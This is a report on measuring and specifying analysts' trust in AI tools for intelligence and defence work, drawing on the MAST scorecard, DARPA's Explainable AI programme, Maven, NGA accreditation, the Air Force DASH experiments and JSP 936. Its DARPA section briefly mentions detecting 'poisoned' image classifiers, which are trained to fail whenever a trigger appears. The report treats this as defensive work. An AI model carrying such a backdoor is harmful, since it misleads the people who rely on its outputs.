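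A trial with three groups of analysts could answer the question. An agency would recruit willing analysts and assign them to the groups at random before design work began. Developers would build two versions of a tool with the same data, budget and deadline, one from a written specification and the other with help from one of the groups.

| Group | Helped to build a tool? | Version used |
|---|---|---|
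| A | No | Built from the specification |
| B | No | Built with analysts |
| C | Yes | Built with analysts |

Comparing groups A and B would show whether involvement had produced a better tool, and comparing B and C would show how taking part affects the analysts themselves. If group C accepted more correct outputs and fewer incorrect ones than group B, its members would have learned when to rely on the tool. If they accepted more of both, a sense of ownership would be the likelier explanation. The agency could add a fourth group that received the jointly built version and a one-page note of its known faults. If this group did as well as group C, the agency could give other analysts most of the benefit of taking part by distributing the note with the tool.

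Everyone would work through past cases for which the agency now knows the answers and on which neither version of the tool was trained. The cases would include messages that the tool wrongly discarded and messages that it wrongly flagged. Researchers would record which messages analysts missed, which of the tool's errors they accepted and how long they took, and would ask about trust separately. They would also need to count the hours that group C spent on design, since those analysts would otherwise have been producing intelligence.

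The trial would need far more people than the interviews did. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 30 per cent in the share of wrong outputs that analysts accept, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would need about 350 independent decisions per group. But decisions by the same analyst tend to be similar, so more are needed. If each analyst sees 20 wrong outputs and the correlation between her decisions is 0.1, the required number is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Each group then needs about 51 analysts, which makes roughly 150 for three groups. Hood's second experiment recruited 124 people from a single American agency, so recruiting 150 would be ambitious but not unrealistic.

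Even a clear result would come from only one pair of tools, and the team that worked with analysts might have had better programmers. An agency that builds many small tools could deal with this by choosing at random which projects include analysts from the start, then testing all the finished tools the same way. The CIA reportedly tested 300 AI projects in one year, so at least one service may have enough projects to try this.

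## Turning the factors into written, testable requirements

The agency that buys or builds a tool has to define "good enough" in writing before anyone can check whether the tool qualifies. A requirement is testable if two competent testers would reach the same verdict and a bad tool could fail it. It must therefore state what the testers will measure, on what material, with which users, and what result counts as a pass.

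The requirement "The system shall be trusted" doesn't specify who should trust the system or for which task. A supplier could meet it by making the screen look better, and a reliable tool could fail it because analysts remembered one bad week. "The system shall be trustworthy" sets the right goal, but testers can't measure it until it is split into narrower requirements, such as a maximum error rate on a given kind of message.

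### MITRE's ten themes

Researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit, found that studies of how people work with automation seldom influenced the design of military systems. In *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017) screened 76 papers, summarised 39 and sorted the advice into ten themes, four of which bear most directly on trust.

| Theme | What it means | Example of a general requirement |
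|---|---|---|
| Observability | People can see what the software is doing | Give information about its past performance in specific contexts |
| Predictability | People can tell what it will do next | Communicate its goals, abilities and limitations |
| Directability | People can redirect or stop it | Let the operator override it and take manual control |
| Calibrated trust | People know when and how much to rely on it | Show where it is reliable, where it needs more oversight and where its performance is unacceptable |

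The other six are directing people's attention, exploring several solutions, adapting to the unexpected, keeping a shared understanding of the task, presenting information clearly and running the design process well.

A year later, the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) provided a long list of general requirements and a method for adapting them to a particular system. The design team interviews at least three to five experts in each role, for about 90 minutes each. The first half-hour covers the job and its existing automation, and the rest covers how the expert and the new software would work together. The team then tags the notes by theme and uses them to make the general requirements specific. For an automated telescope, "the operator can redirect the automation's tasks" became two requirements: the operator must be able to change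 the scan pattern, and to intervene if the software starts to close the dome.

The interviews supply details that a developer would not think of. One interviewee wanted to be able to override a route analysis because a dry creek bed may become impassable after three days of rain. Developers given only a requirement for "human control" would not have known which kind of control mattered.

Most of the resulting requirements concern what the software offers, not how well people use it. A tester can confirm that the override exists, but can't tell from the requirement alone whether anyone will use it at the right moment. Some of the general requirements also need a number before anyone can test them. For example, one is that the automation should minimise false alarms, but a system that flags nothing would meet it. McDermott and colleagues write that requirements should be precise and evaluable,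 but they deliberately left the general ones broad, so the team that adapts them has to set the pass marks.

They also tried out a form for judging an existing system by applying it to a prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles. Users could follow the software's progress on a green bar but could not see why it had started some actions by itself. The users' answers became shorter and less useful as they worked through the written questions, and the researchers recommend asking the questions in an interview instead.

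### A scorecard from intelligence standards

American intelligence agencies already have written standards for good analysis, in a document called Intelligence Community Directive 203. Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, proposed judging AI tools by the same standards as human analysts. Their scorecard, known as MAST, has nine criteria:

- sourcing
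- uncertainty
- distinguishing evidence from assumptions and judgements
- analysis of alternatives
- relevance to the customer
- logical argument
- consistency with earlier judgements
- accuracy
- visual presentation

Each criterion is rated from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). A summarising tool scores well on the third criterion if it shows which reports a summary came from and links to them. It scores poorly on the alternatives criterion if it offers only one summary when the material is noisy enough to need several.

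Analysts know these standards, which is an advantage over a scheme from outside the profession. The scorecard may also affect what governments buy. According to ASU News' *Trust, but verify* (2023), the researchers who tested it at Arizona State University wanted to help government and industry acquire AI that people will feel confident using.

Its main weakness is that nearly all the criteria concern what a tool displays. Blasch and colleagues describe even "accuracy" largely as expressing judgements clearly, with a stated likelihood and timing. A tool that clearly labels its outputs "very likely" but is wrong half the time could still fit that description well, so an agency would need a separate requirement for the error rate.

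*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) partly fills this gap with a design method based on the scorecard. A team first decides what the tool must do and which error rates are acceptable, then sets a target rating for each criterion. The team tests mock-ups and later working prototypes against both sets of goals.

They used the method to design READIT, an assistant that summarises documents for intelligence reports. For the first version, 43 people recruited online watched a video mock-up of a tool for monitoring social media, but did not use it. A high-scoring design got better ratings than a low-scoring one on eight of the nine criteria and was trusted more, although the tool did not yet work. The team then dropped the design, because feedback suggested that it could not become a credible working prototype, and there was no suitable dataset for testing it.

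### Facewise and the second READIT

Salehi, Ba and colleagues next tested working software in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023). They built a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of each of two tools and randomly assigned professionals to them.

Facewise compares the photograph on an identity document with a live one. 152 security officers used it at three American airports, and the researchers kept the results of 146. Each officer first decided alone whether two pictures showed the same person, then saw the software's result and could change their own answer. The high-scoring version also gave a confidence score, warned of expired or altered documents and included a page about the training images.

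For READIT, 23 intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security searched news reports about a fictional city for signs of a terrorist plot. They had about an hour to write a 250-word report, which researchers marked against the known answer. The high-scoring version added a chart of topic clusters, the original documents and information about how the software worked.

| Tool and measure | High-scoring version | Low-scoring version | Statistically significant? |
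|---|---|---|---|
| Facewise: scorecard total (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | Yes |
| Facewise: general trust (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | Yes |
| Facewise: correct decisions | 77% | 75% | No |
| Facewise: average response time | 13.3 seconds | 11.3 seconds | Yes |
| READIT: scorecard total (9 to 36) | 27.8 | 19.9 | Yes |
| READIT: general trust (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 4.42 | No |
| READIT: trust in the tool's purpose (1 to 7) | 4.09 | 2.77 | Yes |
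| READIT: mark for the report (1 to 5) | 2.82 | 3.33 | No |

The high-scoring designs raised some measures of trust without detectably improving the work. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the Facewise results are consistent with anything from a loss of half a percentage point in accuracy to a gain of about four and a half. The READIT results are consistent with anything from a loss of two marks to a gain of one, so the experiment provides very little evidence about whether the extra features helped or hurt.

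The accuracy ratings are more troubling. Both versions of Facewise used the same algorithm, which was right on about 60 per cent of the difficult pairs and more than 95 per cent of the easy ones. Yet officers with the high-scoring version rated its accuracy 2.82 out of 4, while those with the low-scoring version rated it 2.42. The form may be part of the reason. Beside each question, participants read a description of the relevant feature or, in some cases for the low-scoring version, a statement that it was missing, so the form partly measures whether people believe what they have just read.

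Extra features can also mislead. Salehi and colleagues suspect that some analysts thought the larger bubbles in READIT's topic chart were more important, when size indicated how normal a topic was. That mistake would lead analysts searching for something abnormal to the wrong documents. The chart still counted in the tool's favour on the scorecard.

It was not clear that more trust in Facewise was desirable anyway. CAOE's *CHIMERAS*, an article from a research centre at Arizona State, reports that some models in earlier studies had performed worse than the security officers. The follow-up project it describes is improving the algorithms and testing how the timing of advice affects the joint performance of person and software.

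### Five requirements for a triage tool

The triage tool from the earlier examples finds 90 per cent of relevant messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of irrelevant ones. An agency could write one requirement for each factor that affects whether analysts should rely on the tool. The figures below are illustrative, and a real agency would base its own on how much harm each kind of error does. "Accepting" a flag means passing the message to the maritime team.

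| Factor | Requirement | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Highlighted words shall help analysts reject wrong flags | Analysts judge flags with known answers, and a random half of them see the highlighting | Those with highlighting accept significantly fewer wrong flags, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 5 points in right flags accepted |
| Track record | The tool shall find at least 85% of relevant messages and flag no more than 2% of irrelevant ones | 300 relevant and 3,000 irrelevant messages from the past three months | It flags at least 266 of the relevant messages and at most 47 of the irrelevant ones |
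| Approval | The tool shall run only in the version, and on the data, named in a current approval | 40 attempts with a changed model, an expired approval or an unlisted source, and 40 permitted runs | It blocks all 40 forbidden runs and completes all 40 permitted ones |
| Task limits | The tool shall warn the analyst when a message is in a language or format that testers did not cover | 300 messages outside the limits, mixed with 300 inside them | It warns about at least 270 of the first group and at most 15 of the second |
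| Analyst involvement | Five analysts who did not build the tool shall test each release, and any serious fault they find shall stop it | Developers plant ten serious faults in a trial copy, and managers inspect the release log | The analysts report at least eight of the ten, and no release has an unresolved serious fault |

The pass mark for the track record is 266 messages out of 300, rather than 255 (85 per cent), because a tool that really found 85 per cent would reach 255 about half the time by luck, but would reach 266 less than 5 per cent of the time. The tool in the example, which really finds 90 per cent, would pass this part of the test about four times in five. Testing on more messages would reduce the chance of the agency rejecting a good tool through bad luck. The limit on irrelevant messages is necessary because a program could reach 266 by flagging every message.

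If the highlighting fails its test, the agency can remove it and keep the tool. The heatmaps in the radiology experiment described earlier would have failed this test, because radiologists who saw them rejected fewer of the model's mistakes.

The approval test checks only that the software complies with the approval. Whether the approval was a good decision depends on the evidence behind it, including the results of the other four tests. The tool can warn about an unfamiliar language, but it can't detect whether an officer treats a flag as enough grounds to detain someone. The agency would need a separate rule against that and somebody to check the case files.

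Planted faults keep the analysts' involvement from becoming a formality. Without them, five busy people could glance at a new release, report nothing and let it through. The faults should resemble ones that have caused trouble before, because analysts could easily find ten obvious faults and still miss faults like these.

None of these requirements covers how much analysts trust the tool. A tool could meet all five and still go unused. The agency would want to know if that happened, but the remedy might be better training or a faster connection rather than a different model.

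### When trust rises and decisions get worse

Suppose an agency compares two screens for the same tool. Analysts judge 100 outputs on each screen, 80 of them right and 20 wrong.

| | Plain screen | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Total errors | 22 | 20 |
| Total loss, if accepting a wrong output is 4 times as bad as rejecting a right one | 40 | 56 |

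The redesign prevents eight wrongful rejections but adds six wrongful acceptances. This reduces the total number of errors, but the redesign is still the worse screen whenever a wrongful acceptance does more than 8/6, or about 1.3, times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The gap between analysts' acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs has also shrunk from 50 percentage points to 30, so they have become worse at telling the two apart. The redesign would probably still score better on a trust questionnaire.

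Let *A*_right and *A*_wrong be the rates at which analysts accept right and wrong outputs, and let *p* be the share of outputs that are right. If C_miss is the loss from rejecting a right output and C_false is the loss from accepting a wrong one, the average loss per output is *p*(1 − *A*_right)C_miss + (1 − *p*)*A*_wrong C_false. An agency can use this formula to set a pass mark that reflects the harm each error does, which it cannot do with a trust score.

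Experiments on face recognition show why it helps to measure behaviour directly. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied how an algorithm's earlier decision biases people who then compare the same faces, and noted that few researchers had measured this explicitly. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) cites research in which wrong machine labels made people less precise even after a warning that the machine could be mistaken. People given such a warning might truthfully report scepticism on a questionnaire and still let the label influence them.

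Different trust questionnaires can also give different results. Salehi and colleagues gave the airport officers two established questionnaires. On a 12-item scale of general trust, the high-scoring Facewise was rated significantly higher. On a 15-item scale about performance, process and purpose, the averages of 4.26 and 4.00 did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the wording may be responsible, because the first scale mixes positive and negative statements and the second has only positive ones. A supplier required to reach a certain trust score would therefore have a reason to choose the questionnaire that favours its system.

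Behavioural measures require outputs whose correctness testers already know. If a tool is right 99 per cent of the time, 1,000 decisions will include only about ten wrong outputs, so testers have to plant more. Analysts who notice an unusual number of errors will then become more careful than they are at work. The result also depends on which errors the testers plant, since almost everyone rejects absurd errors.

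Questionnaires are quick, and an agency can use them for tasks such as causal judgement where nobody knows the right answer. They can also help explain analysts' behaviour. If analysts reject too many good flags, separate scores for performance and purpose may show whether they doubt the tool's accuracy or think it is meant for someone else's job. It makes sense to use questionnaires for diagnosis and to base release decisions on what analysts do.

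An agency can also ask analysts to estimate the tool's accuracy and compare their answers with test results. Suppose analysts estimate that 90 per cent of the tool's flags are right for both emails and transcripts of Dutch telephone calls, but tests show 92 per cent for emails and 60 per cent for transcripts. Their overall trust may look reasonable, yet they trust the flags on transcripts far too much. The agency could turn MITRE's theme of calibrated trust into a testable requirement by specifying that the average estimate for each type of material be within 10 percentage points of the test result.

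### Measures for language-model tools

Researchers have begun to write trust scales for AI, including language models. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, 2025) presents TILLMI, a six-item index validated with 1,000 Americans. It separates cognitive trust, which rests on reasons to think the model competent, from affective trust, which is closer to an emotional bond. More extraverted people and those more open to experience trusted language models more, while more neurotic people and those who had never used one trusted them less. A difference in scores between two offices could therefore reflect differences in staff personality and experience rather than in the tools they use.

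The Trust in AI Scale has 11 items and produces two scores, one for "human-like" trust, which covers benevolence and integrity, and one for trust in how well the system functions. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) reports that people's answers within each part were very consistent, with reliability coefficients of 0.94 and 0.95 out of a possible 1. This means that the questions in each part measure much the same attitude, whether or not that attitude is justified. Separate scores could still be useful to an agency, because a chatbot that becomes friendlier without becoming more accurate might raise the first score and leave the second unchanged.

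Analysts' behaviour is harder to measure when a tool gives no direct recommendation to accept or reject. Salehi and colleagues point out that calibrated trust is difficult to define for READIT for this reason. It is also difficult to define for a model that drafts text, because an analyst may keep some sentences, rewrite others and delete the rest.

Testers could count individual statements instead. They might take 20 summaries, add 40 false statements and remove 20 important facts, then ask analysts to write assessments from the summaries with the source documents at hand. The testers would count how many false statements remained in the assessments, how many missing facts the analysts restored and how many true statements they needlessly deleted. The pass mark might be at most four false statements remaining and at least 15 missing facts restored. The second requirement would probably be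 harder to meet, because citations don't show what a summary has left out.

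## How defence and intelligence organisations have applied the requirements

Defence organisations have worked on all of these factors over the past ten years, though usually on one or two at a time. The British Ministry of Defence has come closest to writing rules that cover them together. Organisations have published fewer results than rules, and most of the results come from the organisation that built or uses the tool.

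### DARPA and explanations

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, began with explanations, planning its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and running it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the goal as AI systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust. This required building models that were easier to explain, designing screens that presented the explanations well, and working out what people need from an explanation.

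The programme's evaluation model, which Mueller and colleagues describe, assumed that a good explanation would give users a more accurate idea of how the system works, that this would improve their performance, and that appropriate trust would follow. Evaluators were to measure both the AI alone and the person and AI together, because an explainable drone might be slower than an ordinary one but succeed more often.

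In the DARPA slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek reports the agency's findings from user studies with about 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues found the opposite on two of their three tasks, and the slides give no effect sizes to help settle the disagreement.

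According to Turek, letting users give a self-driving car written rules, as well as receive explanations from it, made the car safer and raised trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved. The improvement in safety is a good reason to let users give advice, and the added trust is welcome only because the car became safer.

Some of the clearest benefits went to developers and testers. One technique compares the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence it learned from, and can correct a wrong label. On aircraft pictures it raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent, removing about one error in nine. Another tool helped people find "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to fail whenever a particular trigger appears in the image. As of September 2020, people using the tool did better at this than automated systems alone. Such a tool would help the staff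 who approve a classifier, but would be of little use to an analyst looking at one image.

The slides also describe radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain an algorithm and then predicted its answer better than they predicted the patient's condition. Learning how the algorithm behaved could help them notice its mistakes, but the experiment with photographs of meals showed that predicting an AI's answer is a poor test of whether an explanation helps people decide well.

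For decisions that have no right answer, Turek proposes giving the same scenarios to an AI and to a group of experienced human decision-makers, then measuring how closely the AI's choices match the spread of theirs. An intelligence agency could try this for causal judgements and recommendations. Because the method measures agreement with experts, a tool that shared their mistakes would score well.

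DARPA's own staff wrote most of this account. The programme paid more attention to users than much defence research did at the time. Konaev and colleagues found in 2021 that few American military research programmes studied trust directly, and that most tried to "build trust into the system" by adding features such as explanations and audit records.

### Maven's track record

Project Maven has been in use long enough to have a track record, but little of it is public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. Its models detect objects, and other military software, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, displays the detections to users.

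NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists better accuracy among the ways Maven has helped military commands, to the point where models "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The page gives no figures, and it is unclear from the wording whether the models have reached that level or are still approaching it.

In February 2024, Bloomberg published figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System and helped to shape it. The corps's personnel identified a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose rate fell below 30 per cent in snow. NGA may well have improved the models since, but an analyst still needs this sort of information beside a detection, because an overall accuracy rate would not reveal the drop in snow.

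In a study the same year, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that the corps could match the targeting efficiency of a highly regarded headquarters from the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison does not measure how many of the targets were correct, and 20 people have less time to check each one.

Users have influenced Maven's development through a series of exercises in which engineers worked beside soldiers and changed the software in response to what they saw. NGA also wants more analyst feedback on its models, and plans to turn more of the observations that analysts already record in a standard form into training labels. Analysts would then improve the models without extra work, provided that NGA keeps some of their observations out of training and uses them to test the models.

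Maven has gained official standing faster than public evidence about the system has accumulated. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, had decided to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it a secure place in the budget.

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military operations. Its announcement said the purchase took only six months from the statement of requirements, among the fastest in its history. Under principles the allies adopted in 2021, their AI should be traceable, reliable within well-defined uses, open to human intervention and tested throughout its life. The announcement described the software's purpose but included no test results. American experience with Maven is relevant evidence for NATO,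 though allied staff work with different data, languages and rules of engagement.

### NGA's accreditation pilot

NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a pilot scheme in August 2024 called the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports that he wanted a standard framework for evaluating models, which might later guide the whole Pentagon. His reason was that armed forces must positively identify an object before they act on it, and a mistake might end in "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation".

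According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness" of a programme's procedures for developing and testing models, although the name suggests that NGA accredits the models themselves. The British proposal by Hughes and colleagues similarly includes a central body that would accredit each organisation's process for judging its tools. Accrediting procedures means that a new version of a model need not wait for a new accreditation if the team builds and tests it in the accredited way. But a careful team can still produce a bad model, and an analyst who sees the word "accredited" may assume that somebody has checked the model on images like hers.

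An accreditation scheme can show that it works by publishing how many programmes applied, how many failed and what they had to change. DefenseScoop reports the aims of AGAIM but no pass marks, and NGA still described the scheme as a pilot when it later appointed Mark Munsell as its chief AI officer. His duties also include GREAT, which trains and certifies developers and users in assessing the risks of AI in imagery work. AGAIM concerns the people who build models, while GREAT also covers those who use them.

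### The Air Force's experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three short experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which developers built tools alongside the people who would use them. The tools recommended actions, which is the task where a wrong output can do the most harm.

In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software that matched weapons to targets. They first watched battle-management crews work without it, and later compared crews with and without the software. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people alone, with accuracy "on par" with that of people. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human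 Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance and workload.

A few days after the Air Force announced these results, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that led the experiments, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the algorithm produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. That is about three times as many options, not 30 times, so the two accounts must be based on different counts. He also said the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The software might recommend an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor.

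The software produces more options than an officer could quickly check. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, about three times as long as the crews took to do the whole job by hand. In practice she would look only at the few solutions ranked highest, so she would be relying on the software's ranking. Comparing the software's eight seconds with the crews' 16 minutes also leaves out the time she spends checking.

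DASH 3 asked seven teams for tools that produced complete plans, according to Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme and is cited in Henley's Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| | People alone | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Share of plans that were viable | 48% | 97% for the best |

The accuracy figures compare typical people with the best machines. Some of the best tool's lead may have been luck. If all seven tools really produced viable plans 85 per cent of the time, and judges assessed 30 plans from each, the highest of the seven scores would average about 93 per cent. The gap between 48 and 97 per cent is far too wide for luck alone to explain, but the average for all seven tools would be a fairer comparison. Henley does not report how many plans the judges assessed or who they were.

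Weather is a more serious gap. Claude gave it as the example of what the software had missed in DASH 2, and Henley reports that the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include it. Staff instead introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that developers had fixed the earlier fault.

Ohlund also said that his team had observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output from a language model), which is reassuring to the extent that the team could recognise them. Henley describes operators who were sceptical at first but came to trust the tools. One lieutenant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good place to start, which sounds like sensible reliance. Testing whether the operators' trust was calibrated would have required planting bad plans and counting how many they approved.

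Officers responsible for the programme announced these initial results from the Air Force's own experiments. The results are good evidence that software can generate plans quickly and that operators can help improve it within two weeks, but much weaker evidence that commanders make better decisions with it.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers several of the factors. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It applies to weapons that can select and attack targets. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before fielding, a system must pass realistic tests, including tests against adversaries who try to defeat it. If the system later changes, for instance because a model has learned from new data, testers must check it again.

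The directive focuses on explaining how to operate the system. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's state, and know how to switch its functions on and off. They must also learn its limits in realistic conditions. The directive does not require an explanation of why the system classified a particular radar track as a missile. This emphasis is probably right for a weapon that leaves its crew only seconds to act.

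Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. Some human-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases from sudden attack are exempt from this review. Patriot and Aegis, the weapons with the best-documented failures of trust, are broadly of this kind, so they are largely exempt too, although the rules on testing and training still apply to them.

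The directive also leaves out most of the tools that analysts use, because software that lists people or buildings for a human to consider is not a weapon, even if somebody later attacks them. An office could therefore comply fully with the directive while its analysts approved targets generated by a badly tested model.

The 2023 version was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI cited it in the published terms of its agreement with the Pentagon. By then fewer staff were available to check compliance, because the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut the office that independently oversees operational testing from 94 people to 46 in May 2025.

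### JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers much more than weapons. It also applies to object recognition in surveillance, decision-support tools and language models that help with personnel work, from the first idea for a system until its retirement.

JSP 936 accepts that it may be impossible to explain a single decision by a machine-learning system in terms people can understand. It says that what matters is "the effectiveness and performance of these systems", and that testing is therefore critical. Teams must still identify everyone who deals with a system, work out what each group needs to know, and fit the explanation to the group. If an AI gives an operator advice, teams should also identify other sources for the same information, so that it is clear how much the advice is likely to influence the operator.

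Together, the rules on track record and task limits require a team to define the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, set performance targets for those conditions, and show that the system meets them with as much confidence as the risk warrants. The team must also decide what the system should do with reasonably foreseeable inputs outside those conditions. If the armed forces buy a civilian product, the team must find out how military use differs and test how the differences affect performance.

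JSP 936 sets no fixed performance thresholds, but it suggests that a new system might have to perform at least as well as whatever it replaces.

Approval depends on the ethical risk that remains after a team has taken precautions.

| Remaining risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the investment committee |
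| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project |

This saves senior people's time, but teams rate the remaining risk on the assumption that their precautions work as intended. A team building an intelligence tool could list "an analyst will review every output" as a precaution, lower its rating from major to moderate, and so avoid needing approval from outside its organisation. Yet the radiologists in the heatmap experiment rejected only about half of the model's mistakes. The rating would be safer if a team could lower it for human review only after measuring how many errors the reviewers catch.

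The UK Ministry of Defence's progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025), describes the work as "at a formative stage", with gaps in skills and data management. Seventeen bodies, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, had each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that suitable checks are in place but does not test or certify systems. More than half of the bodies had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a few were not yet using AI. The report draws on the bodies' own accounts of their progress, but it is frank about the gaps, and the ministry had called the rules an "ideal end state" when it issued them.

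Outsiders point to other obstacles. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* that the ministry still buys AI through a process designed for physical equipment. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but a supplier can hardly estimate the cost of that monitoring until a contract specifies the amount, such as a test on 300 new messages every month. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a machine-written summary and so a weak source, describes a paper that found eight areas of difficulty in applying the rules, including managing evidence and how people interact with AI.

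JSP 936 remains the ministry's main framework, according to *AI in defence*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The ministry committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so a review is due in November 2026. Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not generally available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence project teams. Outsiders can therefore read who approves a "severe" risk but not how a team decides that a risk is severe. A newer guide for AI projects, the AIPH, is meant to match JSP 936, but Burges Salmon, another law firm, found that the guide's section on law and ethics was still in development.

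### How language models reached analysts

Language models arrived faster than anyone designing these schemes expected. In September 2024 SCSP reported that managers of analysts in the United States and Australia had banned generative AI or severely limited it, often to summarising documents. A year later, according to The War Zone, a senior Pentagon official said that fewer than 50,000 of the department's three million people used any form of AI at work. The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil portal in December 2025 and by February had reported more than a million users.

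This was possible because the portal's first model was cleared for sensitive but unclassified information when the portal opened. That clearance means only that the software is secure enough for the network, which is one of the four meanings of "approved". Having a million users doesn't establish a track record of accuracy either, because few of them will have checked the output they received.

UK Ministry of Defence guidance leaves a similar gap. JSP 936 exempts common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot if their output carries little risk, and makes users responsible for checking that output. An analyst might properly use such a tool to tidy the minutes of a meeting. If she then uses the same tool to summarise five field reports, the risk changes, and she may be the only person who knows. Lee (2026), in *Defence AI*, writes that the ministry is already embedding language models in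 work that includes intelligence analysis. He works for a company that sells AI security, so his claim needs better support.

Since March 2026 the ministry has had a platform called the AI Model Arena, where suppliers can test and demonstrate models on defence tasks. This could show how well a model performs specific tasks, which a security clearance does not, if the ministry chooses the test material and reports the failures to its own users. Hogan Lovells also describes a growing tension between suppliers, who may want to restrict how customers use their models, and defence customers, who want to be free to use them for anything lawful. A supplier's restriction may reflect the company's values or something the model does badly, and in the second case an analyst has reason to respect it.

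### The programmes compared

| Programme or rule | Factors it mainly covers | Known results | Who reports them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA Explainable AI, 2017–2021 | Explanation | Helped on harder tasks; useful to developers | DARPA only |
| Maven (US) | Track record, user involvement | Large savings in staff; 60% on tanks in older figures | NGA and the Army corps that used it |
| Maven (NATO) | Written principles on testing and uses | Bought in six months | NATO only, and only on the purchase |
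| AGAIM | Approval of development and testing | None published at launch | – |
| DASH 2 and 3 | User involvement, track record | Much faster; best tool 97% viable | Air Force only |
| Directive 3000.09 | Testing, approval, operator understanding | A rule, so no performance figures | – |
| JSP 936 | All, with most weight on testing and approval | Early stage, with skills gaps | The ministry only |

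Self-reported results have some value as evidence. The Army corps published figures in which its system did worse than its people, and a general on the team that led the DASH experiments described the experiments' faults. Both had less reason to invent bad news than good news, so these admissions deserve more weight than the surrounding claims of success.

### The dispute over speed

Everyone involved accepts that approval can come too early or too late, but they disagree about which mistake is now more common. UK Ministry of Defence officials write that without proper assurance the armed forces may use systems "too soon when they are still unsafe, or too late".

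Those who want more speed argue that delay can also cause harm, because a warning may go unread while a committee meets. SCSP advised managers to plan for what language models would be able to do in three to five years, since anyone who judges them by their current faults will always be behind. A committee of the UK Parliament told the ministry to treat AI as an integral part of how it solves problems. SCSP's forecast has held up well, as the models have improved greatly since 2024. The forecast justifies preparing networks and training early, but not relying on a particular model before it can do the job.

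American policy has shifted firmly towards faster adoption. In a January 2026 strategy, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove, created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and asked that the newest commercial models reach users within 30 days of public release.

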